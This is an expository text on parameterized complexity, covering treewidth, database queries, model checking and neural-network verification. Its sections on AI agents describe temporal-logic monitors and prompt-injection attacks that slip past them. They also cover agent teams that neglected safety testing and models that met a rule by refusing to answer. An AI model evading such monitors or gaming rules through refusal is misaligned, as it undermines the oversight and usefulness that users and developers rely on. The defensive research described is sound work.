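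Gustedt, Mæhle and Telle showed in *The Treewidth of Java Programs* that labelled "break" and "continue" statements can make the treewidth of a Java program arbitrarily large, even though Java has no goto. They then measured packages from Java's standard library and found average treewidths of no more than 2.5, so programmers seldom write code with large treewidth. To avoid relying on this, a checker can reject programs with labelled jumps, which a simple syntax test can detect.

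At width 7, a three-colouring table has at most 3⁸ = 6,561 rows per bag. Compilers can use similar tables to assign a program's variables to a processor's registers, a problem closely related to graph colouring. *Series-Parallel-Loop Decompositions of Control-flow Graphs* (Cai, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) points out that bounded treewidth still allows graphs that cannot occur as control-flow graphs. A clique of six vertices has treewidth 5, but no control-flow graph contains one, because an instruction has at most two successors. The paper instead decomposes the graph according to the program's syntax, and its method solves real instances exactly with up to 20 registers, which covers the 16 in common x86 processors. Earlier exact methods stopped at eight.

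Safety-related checks can have the same form. *On the Tree Width of Ada Programs* mentions a standard way to find a program's worst-case execution time that can be expressed in MSO and therefore takes linear time at bounded treewidth. Small treewidth doesn't make correctness easy to check in general, though, because a control-flow graph leaves out the values of variables. A check on the graph can establish that no path reads a file before opening it, but not that a sorting program sorts. It may also flag a path that no real run would take.

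Networks are another matter. Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, estimated the treewidth of 25 graphs, allowing at least two weeks of computation for each. The exact values were out of reach, so they report lower and upper bounds. Here are six of them:

| Graph | Vertices | Treewidth at least | Treewidth at most |
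|---|---|---|---|
| US power grid | 4,941 | 10 | 18 |
| Royal family tree | 3,007 | 11 | 24 |
| Roads in California | 1,965,206 | 5 | 252 |
| Facebook friendships | 4,039 | 142 | 247 |
| Citations among physics papers | 34,546 | 469 | 9,498 |
| Wikipedia links | 252,335 | 1,007 | 19,876 |

Even the family tree is not very tree-like, partly because cousins married. For the Facebook graph, a three-colouring table would have at least 3¹⁴³ (about 10⁶⁸) possible rows. The queries people put to databases are much simpler, and nearly all have treewidth 1. Courcelle's theorem will not help to check a long report if its statements depend on one another the way physics papers cite one another.

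Part of a network may still be tree-like. Maniu and colleagues removed vertices with few neighbours, as in building a tree decomposition, and stopped when only a dense core remained. For roads and similar networks, the core could be as small as a tenth of the original. For social networks, continuing to large widths made the core bigger, sometimes hundreds of times bigger, because the procedure adds edges between the neighbours of each vertex it removes. Stopping at a width between 5 and 10 often reduced even these graphs considerably. A computer can then use fast methods on the tree-like fringe and slow ones only on the core.

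### Finding the structure

The running times above depend on having a tree decomposition or being able to find one. Computing treewidth exactly is NP-hard, but FPT when parameterized by the treewidth itself. Korhonen and colleagues mention an algorithm that finds a decomposition of width at most about twice the optimum in 2^O(w) · n steps. Their own method computes the exact value in linear time plus a function of w.

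If a prover supplies the decomposition, the checker doesn't have to find one. The checker can test its three required properties in a pass over the bags and edges, and no prover can get a faulty decomposition past this test. The width doesn't have to be minimal, only small enough for the check that follows.

A formula may also become tree-like only after one sets a few variables. For a formula written as a list of clauses, the incidence graph has a vertex for each variable and each clause, and an edge wherever a variable occurs in a clause. If this graph has small treewidth, satisfiability is easy to decide. A strong backdoor to treewidth t is a set of variables such that every way of setting them to true or false leaves a formula whose incidence graph has treewidth at most t. With a strong backdoor of ten variables, a computer can decide satisfiability by solving 1,024 easy formulas. Such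 backdoors are one proposed explanation of why satisfiability solvers do so well in practice.

Serge Gaspers and Stefan Szeider showed in 2013 that if a strong backdoor of size k exists, an FPT algorithm can find one of size at most 2^k. That makes satisfiability FPT with k and t as parameters, but the size bound is weak. When a backdoor of ten variables exists, the algorithm may return one with 1,024 variables, which have about 10³⁰⁸ possible settings.

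The difficulty of finding a backdoor of size k depends sharply on t. In *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues (2026) gave an algorithm for t = 1, where the remaining incidence graphs must be forests (collections of separate trees). Its number of steps is 2^(2^O(k)) times the length of the formula. They proved the problem W[1]-hard for every t ≥ 2, even when clauses have at most three literals. Both results exclude clauses that contain a variable and its negation, which any solver would delete first because they are always true.

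Bilyk and colleagues also gave evidence that the double exponential is necessary. They proved that a significantly better dependence on k would make it possible to solve 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n/log n) steps, which is faster than the algorithms that refuted ETH. Before October 2026, they could have based this evidence on ETH. Their result will remain true even if someone finds a still faster algorithm for 3-SAT, but it would then be less informative.

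Finding the structure is again the hard part. If a prover names ten variables as a strong backdoor to treewidth 2, a checker can try all 1,024 settings and test the treewidth of each remaining formula in linear time. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (2026) discusses weak backdoors, which need only one setting that leaves a satisfiable formula of small treewidth. Finding a weak backdoor is W[2]-hard even for treewidth 1, but the prover can supply the setting along with the variables, so the checker has only one formula to solve. A weak backdoor can prove only that a formula is satisfiable, while a strong one also lets the checker confirm that a formula is unsatisfiable.

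## Short queries and specifications checked against large objects

Courcelle's theorem requires both a short formula and a tree-like object. Often the query is short but the object has no helpful structure. A company might run a ten-word query on a terabyte of records, or check a one-line rule against a log of everything an AI system did last month. The natural parameter is then the length of the query or rule, and n is the size of the data.

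### Data complexity and combined complexity

Vardi (1982), in *The Complexity of Relational Query Languages*, distinguished two ways of measuring how hard a query is to evaluate. Data complexity fixes the query and lets only the data grow. Combined complexity counts both the query and the data as input.

The standard query languages are all easy by the first measure, data complexity. Course slides from the University of Washington (2013) show how to evaluate a query with four variables using four nested loops over the data, which takes about n⁴ steps and is therefore polynomial. A query with forty variables also has polynomial data complexity. But even with four variables, a million entries would require 10²⁴ steps, or about 32 million years at a billion steps a second.

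Combined complexity, by contrast, can overstate the difficulty of short queries. By this measure, evaluating even simple queries is NP-complete, and evaluating queries that may use "not" and "every" is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These results allow the query to be as long as the database, so we can't tell from them how long a ten-word query on a terabyte of data will take.

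Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1997), in *On the Complexity of Database Queries*, proposed making the query's length a parameter. They argued that a running time of n^q for a query of length q "hardly qualifies as tractable", even when q is small, and looked for FPT algorithms instead.

### Two short questions with very different costs

A conjunctive query is a list of conditions joined by "and". For example, we could ask a database of corroborations for ten sources x₁, …, x₁₀ such that x₁ corroborates x₂, x₁ corroborates x₃, and so on for all 45 pairs. This is the Clique problem with k = 10, written as a query whose length is about k². An FPT algorithm for conjunctive queries, with query length as the parameter, would give one for Clique, so evaluating them is W[1]-hard. Nested loops over n sources take about n^k steps.

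Richer languages are harder still. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that queries with "not" and "every" are hard for every level of the W-hierarchy. Languages with recursion, which can follow a chain of references of any length, are provably hard without any conjecture. Vardi found queries, with length polynomial in k, that a computer can evaluate in n^k steps but not in n^(k−1).

The second question is about behaviour over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, describes sequences of events with the words "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Given a system with n states and transitions, model checking asks whether every possible run of the system satisfies a formula φ. (If the system consists of many interacting components, n may itself be exponential in their number.) The problem is PSPACE-complete, so by combined complexity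 it is at least as hard as evaluating conjunctive queries. Yet Orna Lichtenstein and Pnueli showed in 1985 that it takes only

2^O(|φ|) · n

steps, where |φ| is the length of the formula. They argued that the exponential is tolerable because the formulas people want to check are short.

One example is the rule "whenever a customer requests a refund, a reply eventually follows". The algorithm looks for a run that breaks this rule, with a request that is never followed by a reply. An automaton with two states can recognise such a run. It starts in the first state, and at any request it can either stay there or move to the second state, which represents the assumption that no reply will come. If a reply does come, that attempt ends. The automaton accepts if it can stay in the second state forever.

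The computer then pairs every state of the system with every state of the automaton, so a system with a million states gives two million pairs. An arrow leads from one pair to another wherever both the system and the automaton can make the move. The rule fails exactly when some path from the start leads to a loop of pairs in which the automaton is always in its second state, because the system could then go round that loop forever without replying. An ordinary graph search checks for such a loop in time proportional to the number of pairs and arrows.

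For a longer formula, each state of the automaton records which parts of the formula must be true at that point in the run. "Always p" requires p now and "always p" at the next step. "Eventually p" requires either p now or "eventually p" at the next step, and the automaton rejects runs in which p is postponed forever. A formula with |φ| parts has at most 2^|φ| combinations of them, which accounts for the exponential. The tower of exponentials seen with MSO does not arise here, because the algorithm negates the formula before building the automaton and so never has to negate a nondeterministic automaton.

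To check an LTL formula, the computer only needs to keep track of which parts of the formula are still outstanding, however long the run has been. Clique differs because the computer has to store which of the ten sources it has chosen so far, and there are about n^k possibilities.

Long specifications also tend to be lists of short rules, and a system satisfies the list exactly when it satisfies each rule. Checking seventeen rules of length ten separately takes roughly 17 × 2¹⁰ · n steps, whereas checking a single formula of length 170 could take 2¹⁷⁰ · n. The parameter also depends on the specification language. First-order logic can express exactly the same properties of sequences as LTL, sometimes in far shorter formulas, so a property's parameter may be small in first-order logic but very large in LTL.

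### Queries with a tree-like structure

Maniu and colleagues found that the conditions in most real queries can be arranged in a tree. This makes these queries much easier than Clique. Suppose we want to find everyone who wrote a report that somebody approved and that cites a retracted source. The query has four conditions: a wrote r, r cites s, s is retracted, and b approved r. We can arrange them in a tree with "a wrote r" at the root, "r cites s" and "b approved r" below it, and "s is retracted" below "r cites s". For each variable, the conditions that mention it form a connected part of the tree. A tree with this property is called a join tree, and a query that has one is called acyclic.

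Mihalis Yannakakis published an algorithm for acyclic queries in 1981. For this query it works as follows:

1. For each condition, make a table of the rows in the database that satisfy it.
2. Start at the bottom of the tree. Delete every citation whose source is not in the table of retracted sources.
3. Move up. Delete every row of "a wrote r" whose report no longer has a citation, or has no approval.
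4. If the root's table is empty, the query has no answer. Otherwise, each remaining row is part of one.
5. To list complete answers, go down the tree and delete rows with no match above them. Then go up once more, combining the tables and keeping only the columns the query asks for.

Step 4 is correct because the branches below "a wrote r" share only the report r, so the choice of citation can't conflict with the choice of approval. If each table has a million rows, there are 10²⁴ ways to pick one row from each, but the algorithm needs only three comparisons between pairs of tables, at about 20 million steps each. The algorithm runs in polynomial time even in combined complexity.

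Acyclic queries become NP-complete in combined complexity when they can require two variables to differ, as in "employees who work on two *different* projects". Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that they remain FPT. Their algorithm colours the data randomly, as in the colour-coding method for k-Path, and requires variables that must differ to have different colours. Conditions that compare the size of two values, such as "earns more than", make the problem W[1]-hard again. The proof encodes Clique by packing many facts about a graph into the order of a list of large numbers.

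Some queries are only nearly acyclic. A query's treewidth is that of the graph with a vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a condition. A computer can evaluate a query of treewidth w with tables of at most n^(w+1) rows. The query for a ring of ten reports, each citing the next, has treewidth 2, so n³ rows suffice instead of n¹⁰ combinations. The query for ten corroborating sources has treewidth 9, so the bound is still n¹⁰.

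Treewidth overstates the difficulty when a condition involves many variables. A single condition on a table with twenty columns has treewidth 19, although evaluating it only requires reading the table. Georg Gottlob, Nicola Leone and Francesco Scarcello introduced hypertree width around 1999 to correct this. It counts the conditions needed to cover the variables in each bag of the decomposition, instead of the variables themselves. The exact definition adds a requirement that makes good decompositions easier to find. Acyclic queries have hypertree width 1, and the ring has hypertree width 2. At width w, a computer can combine up to w tables for each bag and then run Yannakakis's algorithm on the results. If the original tables have m rows each, the combined tables have at most m^w rows.

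Martin Grohe proved in 2003 that, for a class of queries whose conditions have a limited number of columns, evaluation takes polynomial time if the treewidth stays below some limit once redundant conditions are removed. Otherwise, evaluation is not even FPT, unless FPT = W[1]. Allowing a factor f(k) therefore makes no additional classes of these queries tractable. Removing redundant conditions can reduce the treewidth greatly. For example, a query might specify a hundred sources arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, with neighbours corroborating each other. If the sources don't have to be different, two that corroborate each other can alternate across the whole grid, so the query is equivalent to checking whether any such pair exists.

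Grohe's theorem doesn't depend on ETH. Dániel Marx later found the corresponding boundary for FPT evaluation when conditions may have any number of columns, but the hardness proof relied on ETH and is no longer supported.

### Checking an agent's log against a rule

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as programs that send e-mail or issue refunds. Its log is a long sequence of calls and results. Developers have begun to check such logs against short rules written in temporal logic. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls temporal logic the dominant specification language for verifying these agents.

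A log records only one run, so checking it is easier than model checking. A computer can read a finished log backwards and note at each step which parts of the rule are true from there on. "Eventually p" is true at a step if p is true there or if "eventually p" is true at the next step. For a rule φ and a log of n steps, this takes about |φ|·n operations, with no exponential factor.

To block a bad call, a monitor must check the rule during the run. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) does this by rewriting the rule after every action into what the rest of the run must satisfy. The rule "no refund until an approval" stays the same while neither happens. An approval turns it into "true", and a refund before any approval turns it into "false". A rule such as "every invoice is eventually paid" never becomes false during the run, because payment could still come,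 so a monitor can judge it only when the run ends.

The contracts in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) work in a similar way, and the time needed to check a call does not depend on the length of the log. Two of the three authors are at Sponsio Labs, whose software their system grew out of. They measured 0.16 milliseconds per call on a laptop, so a log of 100,000 calls takes 16 seconds. On customer-service tasks with between one and seventeen rules each, the monitor raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent correctly refused from 32% to 98%. The agent completed 90% of the permitted tasks, compared with 91% without the monitor. Putting the rules in the agent's instructions instead worked much less well as the number of rules grew, and with ten or more the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks.

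*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another system, in which a logic solver checks each call while the model is still writing it. This raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models completed more tasks.

Alamdari and colleagues tested whether language models can read a log and report violations of a rule, using artificial logs and rules such as "A happens, and later B". Smaller models began to fail when A and B were about ten steps apart, and at longer distances they did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled the simple rules but became less accurate on complicated ones as the distance, the number of rules or the number of facts per step increased. In a separate test on logs from simulated environments, telling the models which facts were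 true at every step did not reliably help, so the difficulty was in combining events over time. The best results came from having a language model label each event and a program apply the rule to the labels, which leaves a human reviewer only the one-line rule to read. Even small models used as labellers did better than large ones working alone.

Rules that refer to particular values can bring back a running time whose exponent depends on the rule. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule can say that every file the agent reads must eventually be written back. The program substitutes each file in the log into the rule and checks the resulting formulas one by one. With r nested quantifiers of this kind, there may be n^r formulas, and a rule that asks for ten sources that all corroborate one another can be written with ten quantifiers. The rules people write for agents rarely compare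 more than two or three values, so r stays small, but limiting r is wise in a checker that accepts rules from others.

### What a short rule leaves out

A rule that takes little computation to check can still fail to cover important cases. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded agent runs. Each rule prohibited one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information out, without an earlier approval. In one collection, 136 of 483 attacks ended in an action outside these five kinds, such as editing a spam filter.

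In another collection, AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the logs. None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, because the user speaks only once, at the start. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore flagged every transfer. A rule that made better use of the log flagged only transfers to people who had not appeared in earlier account records. On the banking tasks, this lowered false alarms from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70%.

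Xiao and colleagues did better on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o as the agent, their rules cut the success rate of the main attack from 47.7% to 11.1% and blocked only one harmless task that the agent would otherwise have completed. But the team took the list of legitimate recipients partly from each task's reference solution, which a monitor in real use would not have. Across all the models they tested, 82% of the attacks the rules missed involved no malicious tool call, so no rule about tool calls could catch them. Some of these attacks only changed what the agent wrote in its reply.

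Plain temporal logic cannot directly express some properties. *SoK* (2026) gives the example of a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window, which requires counting and averaging. Other rules are easy to state but also easy to satisfy in unintended ways. Elkoussy and Perez required every name, file path and number in an agent's answer to appear in the output of some tool. An agent that refuses to answer complies because it mentions none of these. When they told models to answer only from evidence, compliance rose, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals.

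The checker controls the length of a rule but not the number of contradictions in a report, so rule length is a dependable parameter. A short rule is not necessarily useful, though, since the shortest rule forbids nothing. Similarly, a theorem's statement may be short because it omits a necessary condition. Computing time is rarely a reason to leave a rule out, because twenty rules take only about twenty times as long to check as one. But someone has to think of the rules, make sure the log records what they refer to, and notice when two of them conflict. Xiao and colleagues use a solver to look for conflicts, but it can only compare rules that somebody has written.

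## Systems built from many interacting components

Checking a short temporal-logic rule takes time proportional to the number of states in the system, but a system with a short description can have an enormous number of states. Suppose ten agents work on one task, each following its own 100-state procedure, so that the procedures have 1,000 states in total. A joint state records where every agent is in its procedure, so there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states, and a computer examining a billion of them a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. This is state explosion, which *Model Checking in Bits and Pieces* (Namjoshi, 2013) defines as the exponential growth of a program's state space with the number of components active at once. *An introduction to model checking* gives a smaller example, a lift model with a separate process for the passengers on each floor, which has 6,151 states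 at size 4, 35,721 at size 5 and 194,556 at size 6.

So n is now the total length of the components' descriptions, and the natural parameter k is the number of components.

### Synchronized products and a deadlock

A component is a finite set of states with arrows between them, each labelled with an action. A state of the synchronized product of k components consists of one state from each component, and a rule determines which components move at each step. Under strong synchronization, an action happens only if every component has an arrow for it, and then all of them move together. Under binary synchronization, two components move together while the rest wait.

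For example, a system might consist of a buying agent and a selling agent. The buyer starts in state B0. It moves to B1 when it places a small or large order, to B2 when it accepts delivery, and back to B0 when it pays. The seller starts in S0. A small order moves it to S1, delivery moves it to S2, and payment returns it to S0. A large order moves it to S3, where it waits for payment before delivering.

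With one more seller state, S4, for "paid but not delivered", the product has 3 × 5 = 15 joint states. A search from (B0, S0) shows that small orders loop harmlessly through (B1, S1) and (B2, S2). A large order leads to (B1, S3), where the buyer will only accept delivery and the seller will only accept payment. They have no action in common, so the system deadlocks. Inspecting one agent could not reveal this fault, because each agent alone always has a next action.

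Language-model agents can get stuck in a similar way. *DPBench* (2026) seats them at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two forks to eat. If they all follow the same deterministic rule and start by taking the left fork, they deadlock at the first step. They can avoid this by acting at random, following different instructions or exchanging messages.

One action was enough to reach the buyer's deadlock, but the shortest route to a deadlock can take almost as many actions as there are joint states. Ten components with 100 states each can behave like the digits of an odometer in base 100, where each action adds one to the total. If they start at zero and deadlock when every digit is 99, reaching the deadlock takes 10²⁰ − 1 actions, too many for anyone to check by replaying them. Other kinds of certificate are also unlikely to be short in every case,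 because deciding whether a deadlock is reachable is PSPACE-complete.

### Why few components are not enough

For any fixed k, a computer can search the product in about n^k steps, which puts these problems in XP. Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2005), in *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, asked whether f(k) · n^c steps could be enough. For every problem they considered, the answer is no or very probably no.

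Their central problem is reachability, which asks whether the system can get from one given joint state to another. They proved it equivalent, under parameterized reductions, to deciding whether a nondeterministic Turing machine can accept using at most k squares of tape. Limiting the machine to k steps instead gives a W[1]-complete problem. A limit on tape restricts the machine much less, because a machine with k squares and many symbols can run for around n^k steps before it repeats a configuration.

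The reduction from such a machine to a product uses one component to store the symbol on each tape square, one for the machine's internal state, and one for its head position. Each action corresponds to a rule of the machine and a head position. It changes the symbol stored for that square and updates the state and head components, leaving the other squares unchanged. A machine with k tape squares therefore gives k + 2 components, so the new parameter depends only on the old one. In the other direction, a machine can simulate a product by writing each component's state on a separate square, then repeatedly guessing an action and carrying it out.

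The table gives their main results, with k and the length of any formula together as the parameter.

| Question about the product | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is some marked state possible after a given small number of steps? | W[1]-complete |
| Is a formula true that can combine "some next state" and "every next state"? | AW[1]-complete |
| Can the system reach a given joint state? | AW[SAT]-hard |
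| Does some run satisfy an LTL formula? | equivalent to reachability |
| Can two systems always match each other's moves (bisimilarity)? | XP-complete |

AW[1] and AW[SAT] both contain W[1], W[2] and all the other numbered levels of the W-hierarchy, so an FPT algorithm for reachability would also give one for Clique and for Dominating Set. Bisimilarity is harder still, because every problem in XP reduces to it. Since FPT and XP are provably different, bisimilarity has no FPT algorithm, regardless of whether FPT equals W[1]. None of these results uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

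Reachability stays equally hard even with binary synchronization, with only two different actions, or with deterministic components. Demri and colleagues see their results as "arguing against any hope" of tractable algorithms, even when k is much smaller than the size of the components.

The reason is that a small k limits the number of components but not the number of states in each, and the size of the product grows as those numbers are multiplied together. If the number of states per component, s, were also a parameter, the product would have at most s^k states and the problem would be FPT. For example, ten on/off switches have only 1,024 joint states. But a program with a single 32-bit variable has more than four billion states, so s is rarely small for software.

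### Any number of identical components

A protocol for a pool of identical agents should work however many agents join, so the check has to cover every possible number of agents. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can do this in general. A system of m components can simulate a Turing machine with m squares of tape, so an algorithm that decided whether the system reaches a halting state at some size would solve the halting problem. Aminof, Kotek and colleagues (2017) point out in *Parameterized model checking of rendezvous systems* that the question is undecidable even for identical components that communicate in one direction round a ring.

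The question becomes decidable if the system has a computable cutoff, a number c such that a property holds for every system size if it holds for all sizes up to c. Suppose the only condition on a component's move is that some other component, anywhere in the system, is in a certain state. Extra components then never block a move, and roughly, one component waiting in each useful state permits everything that a larger number would. For components with s states, the cutoff is s + 2, and Aminof and colleagues proved that no smaller number works in general.

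Even with a cutoff, the check can require a lot of computation. If each component has s = 100 states, the checker must cover systems of up to 102 components, which have as many as 10²⁰⁴ joint states. Aminof and colleagues found that it is better to build one automaton that describes what a single component can do in systems of all sizes. Its size grows like 2^s, about 10³⁰ here. If there is no central controller and the specification is fixed, the check takes only polynomial time in s. Any number of interchangeable components can therefore be easier to check than ten different ones, partly because the checker doesn't need to track which component is in which state.

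Results differ for other forms of communication. When components synchronize in pairs, some systems have no cutoff, even if any two components can synchronize. When components pass a token, an algorithm can compute a cutoff for suitable families of networks with bounded treewidth.

### What practical methods rely on

In 1990 Jerry Burch and colleagues verified a pipelined circuit with more than 10²⁰ states without listing them. Their program stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams. To look up a joint state in such a diagram, the program reads the state's bits in a fixed order and follows an arrow for each bit until it reaches "in the set" or "not in the set". Two points in the diagram merge if everything after them would be the same.

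For example, a diagram can represent the set of joint states in which two 30-bit counters are equal. If it tests the first bit of each counter, then the second bit of each, and so on, it needs about three points per pair of bits, or 90 in all, for a set of more than a billion states. If it tests all of one counter before the other, it needs over a billion points, because each value of the first counter must lead to a different point. The method therefore relies on an order in which little information about the earlier bits is needed later. Engineers can often find one, but Randal Bryant proved that multiplying two numbers requires a diagram of exponential size in every order.

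Partial-order reduction relies on components that mostly don't affect one another. If ten agents each take one step that doesn't affect the others, the steps can happen in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 joint states. All the orders end in the same state, so if the property being checked doesn't depend on the intermediate states, a computer can explore one order and visit eleven states. The reduction shrinks as the steps interfere more with one another.

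Bounded model checking looks for a fault within the first d steps. It writes "some run of d steps breaks the rule" as a logical formula and gives it to a satisfiability solver, so it works best when faults are close to the start. The W[1]-completeness result above means that a fast search is not guaranteed even when both d and k are small, although solvers are often fast. Proving that there is no fault requires a d large enough to cover every case, which for the odometer is about 10²⁰ steps.

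Assume-guarantee reasoning checks each component separately, under assumptions about the others, and then checks that the others meet those assumptions. Namjoshi describes a closely related kind of proof, the split invariant, which makes one claim per component. All the claims must hold at the start, and no move may break them. Suppose the ten agents synchronize in pairs and each claim is a list of states that the agent may be in. A computer then tests 45 pairs of agents, with at most 10,000 combinations of states for each pair, for a total of at most 450,000 cases instead of 10²⁰. An untrusted prover can supply the claims, because the test will catch any that fail.

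But claims about single components can be too weak. Suppose the buyer and seller stop using large orders, which removes the deadlock. The buyer still visits B0, B1 and B2, and the seller S0, S1 and S2, so separate lists of their permitted states also allow (B0, S1), where the buyer wants to order and the seller wants to deliver. That joint state never occurs, but the lists cannot rule it out. The usual remedy is to let both claims refer to a shared record, such as the stage the order has reached. The proof stays small only if the claim about each component needs little information about the others, which depends largely on whoever designs the interface between them. In *Concurrent systems need not be hard*, Walukiewicz also attributes the difficulty to complex interactions and not just to the number of states.

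### Components in a tree-like network

Treewidth is a natural candidate for measuring how simply components interact. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (Lampis and Lu, 2026) examines it for games in which each player's reward depends only on the player's own choice and those of its neighbours in a network. A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even if every player has two options and at most three neighbours.

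Checking whether a player is content requires all the neighbours' choices at once, whereas a three-colouring can be checked one edge at a time. The natural algorithm therefore keeps a table for each bag of the tree decomposition, listing the possible choices of the players in the bag and all their neighbours. With α options per player, at most Δ neighbours each and width w, the running time is about α^((Δ+1)w). An algorithm published in 2015 appeared to remove Δ from the exponent, but Lampis and Lu found a flaw in it and proved that no such algorithm exists unless FPT = W[1].

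The proof encodes Multicolored Clique in a network of small treewidth. In an example where the colours are ten countries with 5,000 sources each, every country has thirteen two-option players who together pick a source by its binary number, for 130 players in all. For each of the 45 pairs of countries, a referee watches the two countries' 26 players. If the two chosen sources do not corroborate each other, the referee starts a game between two further players that never settles, because one always wants to match and the other wants to differ. An equilibrium exists exactly when there are ten sources, one from each country, that form a clique.

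Removing the 135 referees and their partners leaves no two players connected, so the treewidth is at most 135 however many sources each country has. However, the number of players each referee has to watch grows with the number of sources. Small treewidth alone therefore does not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but it is if the numbers of options and neighbours are also parameters.

Lampis and Lu also improved the natural algorithm. In a path-shaped decomposition, at any given point, either at most half of a player's neighbours have already appeared or at most half are still to come, and the table nearly always needs to cover only the smaller group. For branching decompositions, the exponent falls by about a third, which gives a bound of α^(⌊2Δ/3+1⌋w). With two options, six neighbours and width 3, this reduces the bound from 2²¹, about two million, to 2¹⁵, about 33,000. Under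 standard assumptions, bounded treewidth is also necessary for polynomial time when there is a fixed limit on how many players each player depends on. Jiang (2010) proved this in *Pure Nash Equilibria* for networks from which players who affect nobody else have been repeatedly removed.

A tree decomposition helps with equilibria because an equilibrium is a property of one joint state. Reachability concerns whole runs, and it can be hard even at treewidth 1, because a row of components that communicate only with their neighbours can act as the tape of a Turing machine.

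### Teams of AI agents

Two studies from late 2026 compared teams of language-model agents with single agents. They measured how the teams behaved, not how much computation it would take to verify them, so they neither confirm nor contradict the theorems above. A language-model agent also has far more possible states than a 100-state component, because its state includes everything in its context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens.

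Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model in each comparison. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. The size of the gap on this task was a poor guide to its size on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.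 Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix a harmful result when they saw one. In a statistical analysis, testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was weaker for the news task. Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. The study covered only Claude models, and another Claude model labelled the behaviour.

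*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that each served a different user, in 77 scenarios where the users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code. A single coordinator acting for everyone usually did better than a team. On the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol.

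In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Group orders and bookings often failed because an agent committed the group before reading its messages. Other agents had sent it the crucial request in at least 94% of completed cases, but the request was in its context when it committed in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout while the agent had unread messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of the reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% without the rule. A program can enforce this rule by checking one agent's inbox, without searching the team's joint states, but more than a quarter of the reruns still failed.

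## Proving and explaining what a neural network does

A monitor checks a single run of an AI agent, but a proof about the neural network inside the agent could cover every possible input. For instance, it could show that no slight change to a photograph of a stop sign makes the network classify it as a different sign. The long object is now the network, which may have millions of weights, while the property often fits on a line. Possible parameters include the number of inputs, the number of layers and, when the aim is to explain a decision, the size of the explanation.

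### A small network and its linear regions

A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up along with a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The final layer only multiplies and adds. For example, take a network with inputs x and y and one hidden layer of three neurons:

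- a = max(0, x + y − 3)
- b = max(0, x + y + 1)
- c = max(0, x − y)

The output is a + b + c. The verification question is whether every input in a given region produces an output in an allowed set. Here we might ask whether the output is at most 3.5 whenever x and y are both between 0 and 1.

Each neuron switches on or off along a line. The lines x + y = 3, x + y = −1 and x = y cut the plane into six cells, called linear regions because the output is a linear function in each. A computer can find the largest output in a cell by linear programming. In the square we asked about, a is always off and b is always on, so only two of the six cells overlap it. Where x is at least y, the output is 2x + 1, and elsewhere it is x + y + 1. Both are at most 3 on the square, so the property holds.

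The number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs, d. One hidden layer of 100 neurons can cut a 3-dimensional input space into as many as 166,751 cells and a 10-dimensional one into about 2 × 10¹³. A second hidden layer can cut each of these cells again. With ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and n neurons in each hidden layer, there can be on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) cells. Listing them and solving a linear program in each takes about that many steps times a polynomial factor, so verification takes polynomial time for fixed d and ℓ.

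### Hiding a clique in a network

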